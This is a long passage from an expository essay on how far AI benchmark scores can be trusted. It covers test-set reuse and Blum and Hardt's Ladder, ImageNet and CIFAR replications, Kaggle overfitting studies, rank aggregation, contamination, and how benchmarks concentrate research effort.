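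In the Othello research, a second group re-examined the first group's work, confirmed the main finding and corrected part of it, which is how scientists are supposed to check each other's claims. They did this without a leaderboard, but both groups studied the same object, and the rules of Othello determined what was on each square. A researcher who looks for something like "honesty" inside a large language model has no such rules to check the results against.

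Controlled experiments are the third way to do without rankings. In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, the statistician Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues for building the whole field around them. He objects that reviewers reward higher scores and larger systems even when nobody can say which of several changes produced the gain. He proposes that researchers start with an idea about how learning works, derive a "signature" that should appear in real models if the idea is right, and design an experiment to look for it.

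One of his examples concerns the boundary that a network draws between categories. Theorists had proved that, for simple models, ordinary training keeps moving the boundary even after the model classifies every training example correctly. The boundary moves towards the position that leaves the widest possible gap between categories, which is also what a support vector machine looks for. If larger networks behave in the same way, the gap should keep growing after the training error reaches zero. In 2020 Lyu and Li trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR, a set of tiny photographs, and found that the gap did keep growing while the training error stayed flat.

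In another example, Lee and colleagues (2019) compared real image networks with a simplified version of infinite width, whose learning mathematicians had already worked out. They found that the two behave alike early in training.

Both experiments used famous benchmark datasets as research material, much as geneticists use fruit flies. This suggests that a common dataset can be useful even when nobody cares about the ranking. Diaz-Rodriguez himself still sees a role for benchmarks as tools for checking whether a finding holds elsewhere or whether a change has made a system worse.

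Diaz-Rodriguez's examples weaken the case for benchmarks less than they first appear to, because they concern how networks learn. Knowing that a gap widens during training doesn't help a regulator who wants to know whether a model can break into a bank. Without a benchmark score, researchers with rival ideas may well also disagree about whether a pattern is there, because real networks are messy and Diaz-Rodriguez accepts coarse patterns with some exceptions.

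So the claim that benchmarks are necessary seems too strong. Still, every one of these studies depended on a measure that other people could apply, and researchers need something close to a benchmark to determine which of many systems is most capable or how capabilities have changed over time.

### Agreement on scores without agreement on risk

The claim that benchmarks are sufficient is easier to challenge. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on other topics) forecast both near-term developments, including future scores on AI benchmarks, and the chance of human extinction by 2100. Although the two groups broadly agreed about the scores, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median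 superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

If two people expect the same scores but give risk estimates that differ eightfold, publishing the scores will not bring those estimates closer. They must disagree about something else, such as whether high scores lead to real-world power, how hard it is to control a capable system, or how well governments would respond.

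The tournament is evidence against the hope that benchmarks will settle disputes about risk, but a science of capabilities doesn't require them to. There is a science of engines even though two engineers can agree on a car's top speed and disagree about how many people it will kill. The benchmarks of 2022 were also mostly sets of questions. The optimists' and pessimists' predictions might differ more on tests in which an AI system works alone for days, and results from those tests might then change some minds.

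Raji and colleagues dispute that shared benchmarks are enough for a science of AI capabilities. They compare the field's favourite benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. Grover, a Muppet, walks through a room of carrots and a room of things that can tickle you, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

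Their main cases are ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of English-language tasks. ImageNet had about 20 times as many categories as the most popular image tests before it, and one of its creators later described the project as an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". GLUE's creators presented it as a measure of progress towards general-purpose language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that in both cases the builders assembled what was convenient, rather than starting with a theory of vision or language and choosing tasks to represent its parts.

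The common task method didn't have this difficulty in its early years. DARPA wanted machines to transcribe speech, so anyone could check whether a good score on the test meant good transcription in an office. Nobody can do the same for "understanding", because people don't agree on what good understanding would look like. Raji and colleagues don't deny that these benchmarks are useful. They grant, for instance, that GLUE could in principle test a well-defined ability to apply knowledge learned from one language task to another.

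The museum comparison, if taken too far, would rule out most of science. Every drug trial uses a finite number of patients, and doctors still draw conclusions about people who weren't in it. To do that, they need a reason to think that the patients in the trial resemble those people in the ways that matter. Raji and colleagues show that benchmark users seldom give such a reason for claims about general ability, but leave open whether they could.

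### From a score to a conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka try to say what giving a reason would involve. They borrow from the theory of psychological testing, where an intelligence test is of no use until somebody has argued for a particular reading of the results, and they write the basic pattern as

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured scores of a set of models imply a conclusion only when combined with additional assumptions. A researcher should therefore state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion until the evidence supports it.

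They apply this to ImageNet, where the lowest error rate fell from 28.2 per cent to 3.57 per cent between 2010 and 2015. This shows that computers became that much better at recognising what is in a picture only if the scores hold for new photographs of the same kind, then for other collections of images, and finally for the task of classifying images in general.

The error rates are a poor guide. When Recht and colleagues built a fresh test set in 2019 by copying the original procedure, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on it. Small distortions of an image can also cause sharp drops in accuracy. The scoring was odd too, because a system could make five guesses per picture and needed only one to match the official label. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", it would get full marks for "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", but nothing for a list of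 related breeds and street objects that missed the official label, even if everything on the list was in the picture. By one estimate, about a fifth of the images had more than one reasonable label.

The order of the models was far more stable. It held on Recht's new test set, and 16 networks that Kornblith and colleagues tested on other image collections finished in nearly the same order as on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset deliberately different from ImageNet, trained six important model designs on it from scratch, and found that the gains from each design to the next were similar to those on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which methods are better, but not claims about how often a system will be right.

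This is good evidence that shared benchmarks help. Thousands of researchers chose their methods by ImageNet rankings, and most of those choices would have been right for other images too. The evidence exists only because other people built new datasets, which few researchers do for the average benchmark.

Low scores need to be interpreted just as carefully. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used a long-running survey of more than 4,200 American families to predict outcomes for children at age 15, including their grades and whether their household had suffered hardship. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best entry scored 0.23 for hardship and 0.19 for grades. These scores don't by themselves show that nobody can predict how lives turn out.

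That inference holds only if the teams had enough data and the survey recorded what mattered. The data covered nearly 13,000 characteristics, about three for every family, which makes it hard for any method to learn which ones matter. The contest had shown that every method failed, but researchers learned why some predictions had failed only by later interviewing 40 of the children and their families. One girl had done better at school than the models predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, and the survey had no question about that. Freiesleben and Zezulka claim only that predictions from the data people usually have are likely to be poor.

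When a language model scores near zero on a hard benchmark, it may lack the ability, the instructions may have confused it, or the task may depend on a file that the evaluator forgot to supply. The evaluator usually has to read what the model did to tell these explanations apart.

Freiesleben and Zezulka think that claims about the general capabilities of language models are harder to justify than the claims in their two cases. To say that a model has a capability such as legal reasoning, a researcher needs a theory of what legal reasoning is and how it relates to other abilities, and test items that represent the parts the theory identifies. Psychologists have spent decades on such theories for people and still disagree. Nobody knows whether theories of human thinking carry over to language models, so researchers can't simply reuse human tests. Freiesleben and Zezulka still want this work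 to continue, because people who use a model for many different jobs need a general description of what it is good at.

Lotfi and colleagues see a further problem when the question is whether machines can behave intelligently and safely, not just intelligently. The correct label for a photograph of a schnauzer doesn't depend on who grades the test, but whether a system is safe enough depends partly on standards that people have to work out among themselves. They point out that nobody has yet shown that progress on benchmarks tracks progress on questions like this.

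## What a benchmark score can and cannot establish

ImageNet models scored lower on new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. The standard theory of testing predicts roughly the opposite, with scores accurate to within a small margin and the order of closely matched models in doubt. But the theory applies only if nobody chooses a model with earlier test results in mind, and AI researchers have chosen models that way for decades.

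### Models fixed in advance

If a developer finishes a model before anyone draws the test questions, the measured error is a fair estimate of the model's true error, meaning its average error over all possible questions of this kind. With n independent questions, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the two differ by more than ε to 2 × exp(−2ε²n).

If k models take the same test, any of them could be the unlucky one, so the limit is k times as large:

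P(at least one error is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this inequality. To find the margin that covers all k models at once, set the right-hand side equal to d, the risk of failure that the organisers will accept, and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

For a test with 10,000 questions, 1,000 models and a 5 per cent risk of failure, 2k/d is 40,000, and its natural logarithm is about 10.6. Dividing that by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023, so the organisers can be 95 per cent confident that all 1,000 scores lie within 2.3 percentage points of their true values.

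The number of models, k, has little effect on the margin because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. The margin is 1.4 points for one model and 3.0 points for a million. The number of questions matters much more. On the invented 200-question timetable test, the margin for 1,000 models would be about 16 points.

### Models chosen after seeing earlier scores

Hardt observes in his Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay that statisticians prescribed keeping test sets locked away, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet. A developer who hill-climbs on a test set uses earlier scores to choose each new model, so the model depends on the test questions and the inequality no longer applies.

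Blum and Hardt show how bad this can get with an attack that involves no learning. For example, an entrant could submit 1,000 answer sheets filled in by coin flips to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. About half the sheets would score above 50 per cent by luck, typically by less than half a percentage point. The entrant keeps those sheets and builds a final one from their majority answer to each question. Each sheet kept is slightly more likely than chance to be right on any given question, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the final sheet would score about 57 per cent on the leaderboard. On new questions the entrant would score 50 per cent, having learned nothing about the subject.

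In the worst case, the gap between leaderboard scores and true performance grows in proportion to √(k/n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 questions, that is √0.1, or about 32 points. This ignores constant factors, which clearly matter, since the coin-flipping entrant gains only about seven points. The difference in growth rate is more important. Quadrupling the number of models doubles the worst-case bias but raises the margin for models fixed in advance only from 2.3 points to 2.4.

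*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the worst case is milder when each question has many possible answers. With 1,000 categories, as in the ImageNet contest, the paper's upper limit for the same numbers is roughly 10 points, again leaving out constants.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score on the leaderboard only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the step is one point and Alder's current score is 82, two altered versions that score 82.3 and 81.6 both appear as 82, so the developer can't tell which alteration was luckier. A third version that scores 84.2 appears as 84, rounded to a whole point. Since scores run from 0 to 100, the leaderboard can show only about 100 new scores, however many models the developer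 submits.

Whatever the entrants do, the error in the best score stays within a limit that grows in proportion to

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

For the running example, this comes to about 12 points, ignoring constants. That is not impressive, but it would rise to only 13 points with a million submissions, while √(k/n) would allow a bias of more than 100 per cent. Other researchers had shown that, under a standard assumption about hard computing problems, no practical algorithm can keep accurate scores for many more than n² models chosen in response to earlier results. The Ladder avoids this limit because it tracks only the best score so far. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes a randomised version that reduces the error somewhat further. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a related remedy, in which analysts query the test data only through an algorithm whose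 answers barely depend on any single example.

Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder on real entries, using it to recompute the leaderboard for 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions. A few entries in the top ten swapped places, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant. The Ladder changed little because the ordinary leaderboard was already accurate.

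### New photographs for old models

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 can help show whether that contest was typical. By 2019, researchers had competed for almost ten years on the same ImageNet photographs and the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10. Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report CIFAR-10 results, and most of those papers involved many more test runs than they reported. If reusing a test set makes its scores unreliable, scores on these two should have been very unreliable by then.

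In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to check whether image classifiers do as well on new pictures. The sets had 10,000 photographs for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they took pictures from Flickr with upload dates close to those of the originals, then paid Mechanical Turk workers to check them under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers, both graduate students, took the role of the original student labellers. They then ran existing models from about a decade of research on the new pictures.

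Accuracy fell for every model, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9 per cent to 72.2. Under the contest's rule, which allowed five guesses per image, its drop was equal to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three possible parts. The first is chance, which accounts for about one point at most with 10,000 photographs. The second is the effect of reusing the old test set, if developers had fitted their models to its accidental features. The third is any extra difficulty of the new photographs.

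To separate the last two, they looked at how the drop varied between models. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the old test set. If reuse were to blame, some of their apparent gains would be false, and their lead over older models would shrink on new pictures. In fact it grew slightly. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, trailed the best model by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet photographs and by 28.2 on the new ones. Across all the ImageNet models, a straight line fits well:

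new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.69 points for CIFAR-10. The order of the models barely changed.

This is strong evidence against the most worrying kind of overfitting, in which developers move up the leaderboard without improving their models. But reuse could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, and Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment would not have detected this.

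Recht and colleagues could show, though, that the choice of photographs had a large effect on scores. At least ten workers judged whether each candidate picture matched its label. The team then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels, which differed only in how many workers had to agree that a picture matched.

| Choice of photographs | Average share of workers who picked each one | Average change from original accuracy |
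|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers agreed | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most popular in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

A seemingly minor decision about how to clean the data changed the scores in the table by about 14 points. That is as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and its near equivalents, and that gap took years of research to produce.

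*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that most of the headline drop came from this source. Votes from about ten workers give only a rough measure of how clear a picture is, so matching old and new pictures on those votes let harder ones into the new set. After the researchers measured the votes again and corrected for this, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. This makes the original test set look better and means that damage from reuse could account for even less of the drop.

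Larger changes to the source can lower scores much further. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) recreated ImageNet by searching only the captions of LAION, a huge collection of images from the web. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on this new version. ImageNet's workers had looked at each picture before accepting it, which probably favoured typical examples. The pictures within each ImageNet category are much more alike than those in the new version.

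### The Kaggle competitions

Recht and colleagues had to collect new pictures, so they could not fully separate the effect of reusing the test set from that of a change in difficulty. Kaggle competitions avoid this problem. As Netflix did for its film-rating prize, Kaggle splits each test set into a public part for the running leaderboard and a private part that decides the winner. Because Kaggle's split is random, any systematic gap between a model's scores on the two parts is a fairly direct measure of the harm from reuse.

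*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 of these competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The most popular competition scored by simple accuracy, on predicting voting outcomes, drew 35,247 submissions. Its public test set had 249,344 examples, so the √(k/n) rule, taken at face value, would allow a bias of about 38 points, but the public and private scores were almost identical. In a speech recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples, the worst case would allow any score at all, but the best entries did about a point better on the private data than on the public data.

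Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most had average gaps of less than two points, with about equally many in each direction. Five had larger gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues found problems in the design of each. One had not split its data properly at random, another had a public test set of 90 examples, and a third used brain recordings from only seven people.

They did find some overfitting. Small gaps appeared more often than chance would explain, particularly among the top tenth of entries, but were usually under one point. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set and question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable. For the 86 competitions scored in other ways, they had only summary scores, so that evidence is less precise.

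Kaggle entrants know that the hidden half of the data will decide who gets the prize, so they have good reason not to overfit to the public half. A company that only needs a high score for a product announcement has less reason to avoid overfitting. The competitions show that ordinary tuning does little harm, but they are weak evidence about developers who care more about the score than about the ability it is meant to measure.

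### Why the order survived

Why did the order of models carry over when their scores did not? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, as an illustration rather than a proven explanation. Give each photograph a difficulty and each system a skill, and let the system be more likely to answer correctly the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a system with skill s has accuracy

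accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ converts its input into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose σ is 1, one system has skill 1.4 and another has 0.9. On a test with average difficulty 0 they score 84 and 74 per cent. Raise the average difficulty to 0.5 and they score 74 and 61. Both scores have fallen, the better system is still ahead, and its lead has grown from 10 points to 13, much as on the new photographs.

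A score therefore depends on both the system's skill and the difficulty of the pictures, and nobody had ever defined how hard ImageNet's pictures should be. A system's accuracy at recognising dogs is always its accuracy on a particular population of dog photographs. The ranking of systems doesn't depend on which population is chosen, as long as a single scale of skill describes the systems reasonably well and a single scale of difficulty does the same for the pictures.

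Comparisons are also more precise than individual scores, because competing systems tend to fail on the same examples. Suppose two models score 80 and 78 per cent on 10,000 photographs. If their mistakes were unrelated, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.1 points. If one is right and the other wrong on only 4 per cent of the photographs, the margin falls to 0.4 points. Blum and Hardt saw strong overlap in the errors of the leading Kaggle entries. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) uses the similarity of models to explain why years of reusing test sets did so little damage.

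Researchers' habits may have helped too. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who check the test set only to see whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand. The usual way of building neural networks may also produce too narrow a range of models to exploit chance features of the test set, according to Recht and colleagues, who found little evidence to favour either explanation.

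Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, ran a harder test of whether rankings carry over. Their dataset matched ImageNet only in its size and number of categories. They took images from a noisy web crawl and chose them by how similar the surrounding captions were to each category, with no human check of the pictures. The designs they trained on it from scratch finished in the same order as on ImageNet, and the order also held when they adapted networks that had already been trained. Recht and colleagues tested finished models on new pictures, whereas Salaudeen and Hardt tested whether a better design is still better after retraining on different material.

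A dataset with many wrong labels can still rank models correctly if the label errors are unrelated to the models' own mistakes, because they then lower all the scores in a regular way. Suppose one label in ten is wrong on a yes-or-no test. A model that is truly right 90 per cent of the time scores 82, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 74. According to a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems summary, Hardt's group proved that an organiser who wants a good ranking from unreliable annotators should collect just one label per example. The organiser can then use the labour saved to build a larger test set.

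This tolerance disappears near the top of the scale. When the best models make fewer mistakes than the answer key, a model that disagrees with the key is often right. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes a more careful relabelling of the test photographs. Higher scores on the old labels went with higher scores on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but the link weakened among the strongest. Several of the strongest models agreed with the new labels better than the old labels did. Harder benchmarks can have the same problem. People have since found flawed tests in SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, and errors in FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

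### What language models changed

In the ImageNet years, competitors trained on the same photographs, so a higher score usually meant a better method. The test also covered one kind of task, so a single scale of skill was a reasonable approximation. Modern language models train on different data and perform many kinds of tasks, which makes their rankings harder to trust.

Developers who train on most of the web risk contamination, which means that test questions end up in the training data. Careful developers search for them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from well-known benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks that mean the same thing in different words. Outsiders can rarely run such a check on a leading commercial model, because companies keep their training data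 secret.

A model can also gain an advantage even when no test question has leaked. Its developer may know what kinds of questions are on the benchmark and train it on many similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. It isn't cheating in the usual sense, and it may give users a better product. But it can reverse a comparison between two models if one was trained on more questions of this kind.

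Hardt's correction is to fine-tune every model, or train it a little further, on the same examples of the task before the test. In the timetable contest, Alder scored 82 per cent and Birch 79. Suppose the university group now fine-tunes both on the 800 public questions, and Alder rises to 84 and Birch to 88. Alder led at first because it had had more practice, and Birch learns the task better when both get the same training.

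Whether that correction is appropriate depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know which company has the better training method should compare the models after equal preparation. A bus company that will use Alder as sold needs the score of 82. Fine-tuning also requires suitable training examples and a level of access to the model that some companies don't give. It can't undo contamination, since a model that has memorised the answers will still have them.

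The breadth of language models causes a different problem. Developers now test one model on dozens of tasks and combine the results into a single ranking. Hardt likens this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Kenneth Arrow showed around 1950 that no method of combining rankings satisfies every reasonable requirement. As one consequence, adding a weak model to a benchmark can change the order of the top models.

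Suppose the university group expands its test to five tasks and ranks systems by counting how often each one beats another.

| | Alder and Birch only | Cedar added |
|---|---|---|
| Timetables, fares and maps | Alder, Birch | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
| Tickets and service notices | Birch, Alder | Birch, Cedar, Alder |
| Total wins | Alder 3, Birch 2 | Birch 7, Alder 6, Cedar 2 |

Alder leads until Cedar joins. Cedar finishes last, but Birch moves into first place even though neither Alder nor Birch has changed. This could not happen if all five tasks ranked the systems in the same order. Hardt's essay states that, in general, the more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to irrelevant changes. A narrow test is more stable but covers less of what people want from the model. Averaging the raw scores would keep Cedar from changing the order of the other two, but it would give the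 most weight to the tasks with the widest spread of scores, whether or not they matter most.

How a benchmark combines its tasks also affects how easily a developer can rig the result. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks' test data a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. They assumed that training on a task's test data lifts the model to the top on that task and leaves its other scores unchanged. On one leaderboard for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the typical model needed 16 subjects if the ranking used average scores and 44.5 if it used win rates, which count how often a model beats the others. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 24 difficult tasks, the figures were 13 and 22. Win rates were therefore harder to rig, but they also allowed Cedar to change the order,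 so neither method is better in both respects.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, examines this on Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking in which members of the public compare two models' answers. Gordienko and colleagues describe the paper as a detailed account of systematic gaming. Among other practices, it covers selective submission, in which a company privately tests several versions of a model and makes only the most successful one public.

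Selective submission would inflate scores even if every version were equally good. If ten versions would each get 80 per cent of all possible timetable questions right, and luck affects each separately, the best will score about 84 per cent on a test of 200 questions. On 10,000 questions, selection would add only about 0.6 percentage points. The bound for models fixed in advance already allows for this, provided that k counts every version tested, including those the company never discloses. Readers of the leaderboard see only one entry, so they cannot know how large a margin of error to put around it.

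Dynamic benchmarks replace their questions as models improve. Organisers alternate between training models and collecting new questions that those models get wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress under this scheme can stall after a few rounds. Using one model to grade another also has limits, because models are biased in favour of their own answers. Human-checked answers can correct some of that bias, but Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

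### Claims a benchmark supports today

Benchmark scores most easily support the claim that one finished system does better than another at a specific kind of task. The evaluator needs questions that neither developer has seen, enough of them that the gap in scores exceeds the margin of error, and the same test conditions for both systems. The claim is stronger if the same system also scores higher on questions from another source. The evaluator doesn't have to explain why that system is better, because the claim is only about the finished systems.

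Showing that one method is better than another is harder with commercial language models than it was with ImageNet, because these models rarely have the same training data or preparation. Researchers can still compare methods by training their own smaller models, as Salaudeen and Hardt did with image networks, but they then have to argue that the result holds for much larger models.

Running an old model and a new one on the same hidden test shows fairly well whether the new one is better at that test. It doesn't show how much of any gain would carry over to other work, because the new model's developer may have trained it on far more tasks of that kind. If developers have trained their models more on popular test formats each year, a rising line on a chart will exaggerate the general improvement. Comparing the models again after fine-tuning them equally, or on a kind of task that no developer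 had reason to prepare for, would give some idea of how large the exaggeration is.

Benchmark scores give the weakest support to broad rankings of general capability, particularly when the top two models are close. A large and consistent lead across many different tasks is still some evidence of greater capability, since any sensible method of combining the scores would show it. A one-place lead may depend on which other models the organisers included.

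Claims about a system's level of performance are in some ways the hardest to establish. "This system answers 90 per cent of such questions correctly" is sound for random draws from one well-defined collection, if the questions had no influence on the model. It often fails for the next collection, even when careful people build both in the same way. Yet people who worry about dangerous systems mostly want to know about levels. An if-then commitment refers to a fixed threshold, and the fact that this year's model beats last year's doesn't settle whether it has crossed that threshold. Evaluators have to tie the score to something outside the benchmark, for instance by checking whether systems that pass the test can also do the real task under realistic conditions.

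A developer choosing between two versions of a model only needs to know which is better, and a benchmark can show that even when its absolute scores are very inaccurate.

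## How benchmarks direct researchers' effort

A developer who compares two versions of a model on a benchmark keeps the one that scores better. When thousands of researchers use the same benchmark, the scores also affect which problems the field works on and which methods people give up. Critics think this has made AI research too narrow. They have good evidence that the research is concentrated, but weaker evidence that benchmarks caused this, because cheap computing power and company money were pushing researchers in the same direction.

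### From a dataset to a research agenda

A benchmark often begins as a dataset in one group's paper. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compares a benchmark's early spread to that of a viral post, since researchers are more likely to adopt a test that others have already used. Sometimes a single influential paper is enough to popularize a test. For example, a test of whether models make verbs agree with their subjects became much more popular after researchers used it to show an advantage of older network designs over the transformer.

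Once a dataset is well known, researchers take a risk by using a different one. The sociologist Bernard Koch, interviewed in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), points out that a researcher may know of a dataset that suits the problem better and still choose the famous one, because the paper would not look legitimate without it. Reviewers can easily see that 84 per cent beats 82 on a familiar test, but they have to do more work to judge an impressive score on an unfamiliar one.

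The choice of test also affects the choice of method. Koch and Peterson argue that if a paper's significance depends on a top score, the safest career move is to improve the current best system slightly. Each such paper leaves behind code and know-how that make the next improvement easier. Lotfi and colleagues' 2026 position paper describes how an established method comes with years of tuned settings, training recipes and computing infrastructure. Someone with a quite different idea must recreate much of this just to get a comparable score. An idea may also fail just because it doesn't run well on the chips and software researchers already have.

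In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) call it path dependence when a benchmark and a type of model reinforce each other. More people work on the models because they do well on the benchmark, and the benchmark looks more important because the leading models do well on it.

Machine translation shows how hard it is to tell whether this process has held a method back. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated the benchmarks until neural networks overtook them in the mid-2010s. Lotfi and colleagues think that benchmarks and the tools built around statistical systems may have delayed the change. But they also say that neural systems became competitive only after computing power, data and training methods had improved, and the wait for those improvements probably explains most of the delay.

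### Researchers who distrust the rankings

Interviews give some direct evidence of this pressure from reviewers. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, about leaderboards for language models. All three who worked on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, said reviewers expect a comparison with the best existing systems. One said reviewers had asked why a paper hadn't used a larger model, which the researcher's university could not afford to run.

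Participants in other subfields reported no such expectation. Researchers who study how people use computers said their reviewers accept older models, and those in systems and privacy said reviewers care more about things like formal proofs.

Seven of the eight participants thought companies could game fixed benchmarks. One brought up Meta, which had privately tested many versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and entered one that differed substantially from the model it released publicly. Participants still used rankings to narrow down a long list of models. Sadeghi and colleagues write that all eight distrusted rankings but kept using them, although their tally of interview themes lists this attitude in only six interviews. It is also doubtful that rankings guided everyone's work, because five participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Seven relied mainly on recommendations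 from people they knew when choosing a model.

Leaderboards seem to influence what NLP researchers must include in a paper more than which models computer scientists use day to day. They can also push researchers away from crowded problems. One NLP researcher looked for topics where models do badly and leaderboards have little coverage.

The interviewers recruited participants through one Canadian university's computer science department and through referrals, so the study can't show how common any of this is. But the interviews record what researchers think influenced their decisions, which is evidence about causes that publication counts can't provide.

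### How concentrated the work is

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured the concentration using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and datasets run by Facebook's AI researchers. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition. For each task, they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they use only one:

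G = n/(n − 1) × Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers use dataset i, n is the number of datasets, x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset, and the sum runs over every pair of datasets, counted in both directions. Suppose researchers on bus timetables have four datasets and use them 60, 25, 10 and 5 times. The differences between pairs add up to 180, or 360 when counted in both directions. Dividing 360 by 2 × 4² × 25 gives 0.45, and multiplying by 4/3 to correct for the small number of datasets gives 0.60.

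By 2020 the median task also had a Gini coefficient of 0.60. Koch and colleagues compare this with about 0.41 for incomes in the United States and 0.63 in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. It rose more slowly in language research, where the direction of the trend depends on the statistical model.

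A rising Gini coefficient can mean that researchers are abandoning alternatives, or that they are producing many new datasets that hardly anyone adopts. If four new timetable datasets appear and researchers use each of them once, the coefficient rises from 0.60 to about 0.77, even though the leading dataset's share of uses falls from 60 per cent to 58. The coefficient therefore doesn't quite show that communities were using fewer and fewer datasets, as Koch told AIhub.

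Low adoption of datasets made for the task does seem to be part of the explanation. In the median task, 62.5 per cent of the datasets in use were made for that task, but about 58 per cent of the papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks. Image generation was an extreme case, with only 7.5 per cent of papers testing on datasets designed for it.

Just twelve universities, companies and other bodies supplied the datasets for more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses that Koch and colleagues could trace to an institution. Four of the eight leading face recognition datasets had no funders other than companies, the US military or the Chinese government. Koch and colleagues suspect that such organisations shape the field's research questions by supplying its tests, but say that their data cannot confirm this. They also give an innocent explanation for the concentration, which is that good datasets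 are expensive and few organisations have medical records or self-driving car logs to build them from.

A larger survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), found the same uneven pattern in 3,765 vision and language benchmarks, again from Papers With Code. Only about half had results from three or more dates. The most popular 10 per cent of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined, and in vision the same was true of the top 5 per cent.

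Ott and colleagues took 654 benchmarks with longer records and sorted 1,079 histories of the best score by their shape. In 460 the score climbed steadily, in 378 it rose early and then levelled off, and in 241 it stayed flat before a sudden jump. The sorting method can't distinguish a benchmark that researchers solved from one they lost interest in, although the second group is often taken as evidence of saturation. The method scales each history to the reported scores, so a benchmark abandoned at 60 per cent looks the same as one that reached 99.

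When a benchmark saturates, researchers look for another target. Lotfi and colleagues cite *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language model benchmarks, as evidence that saturation is now normal and that the field responds by making new benchmarks. They think researchers should also question whether a higher score on another test is the right goal.

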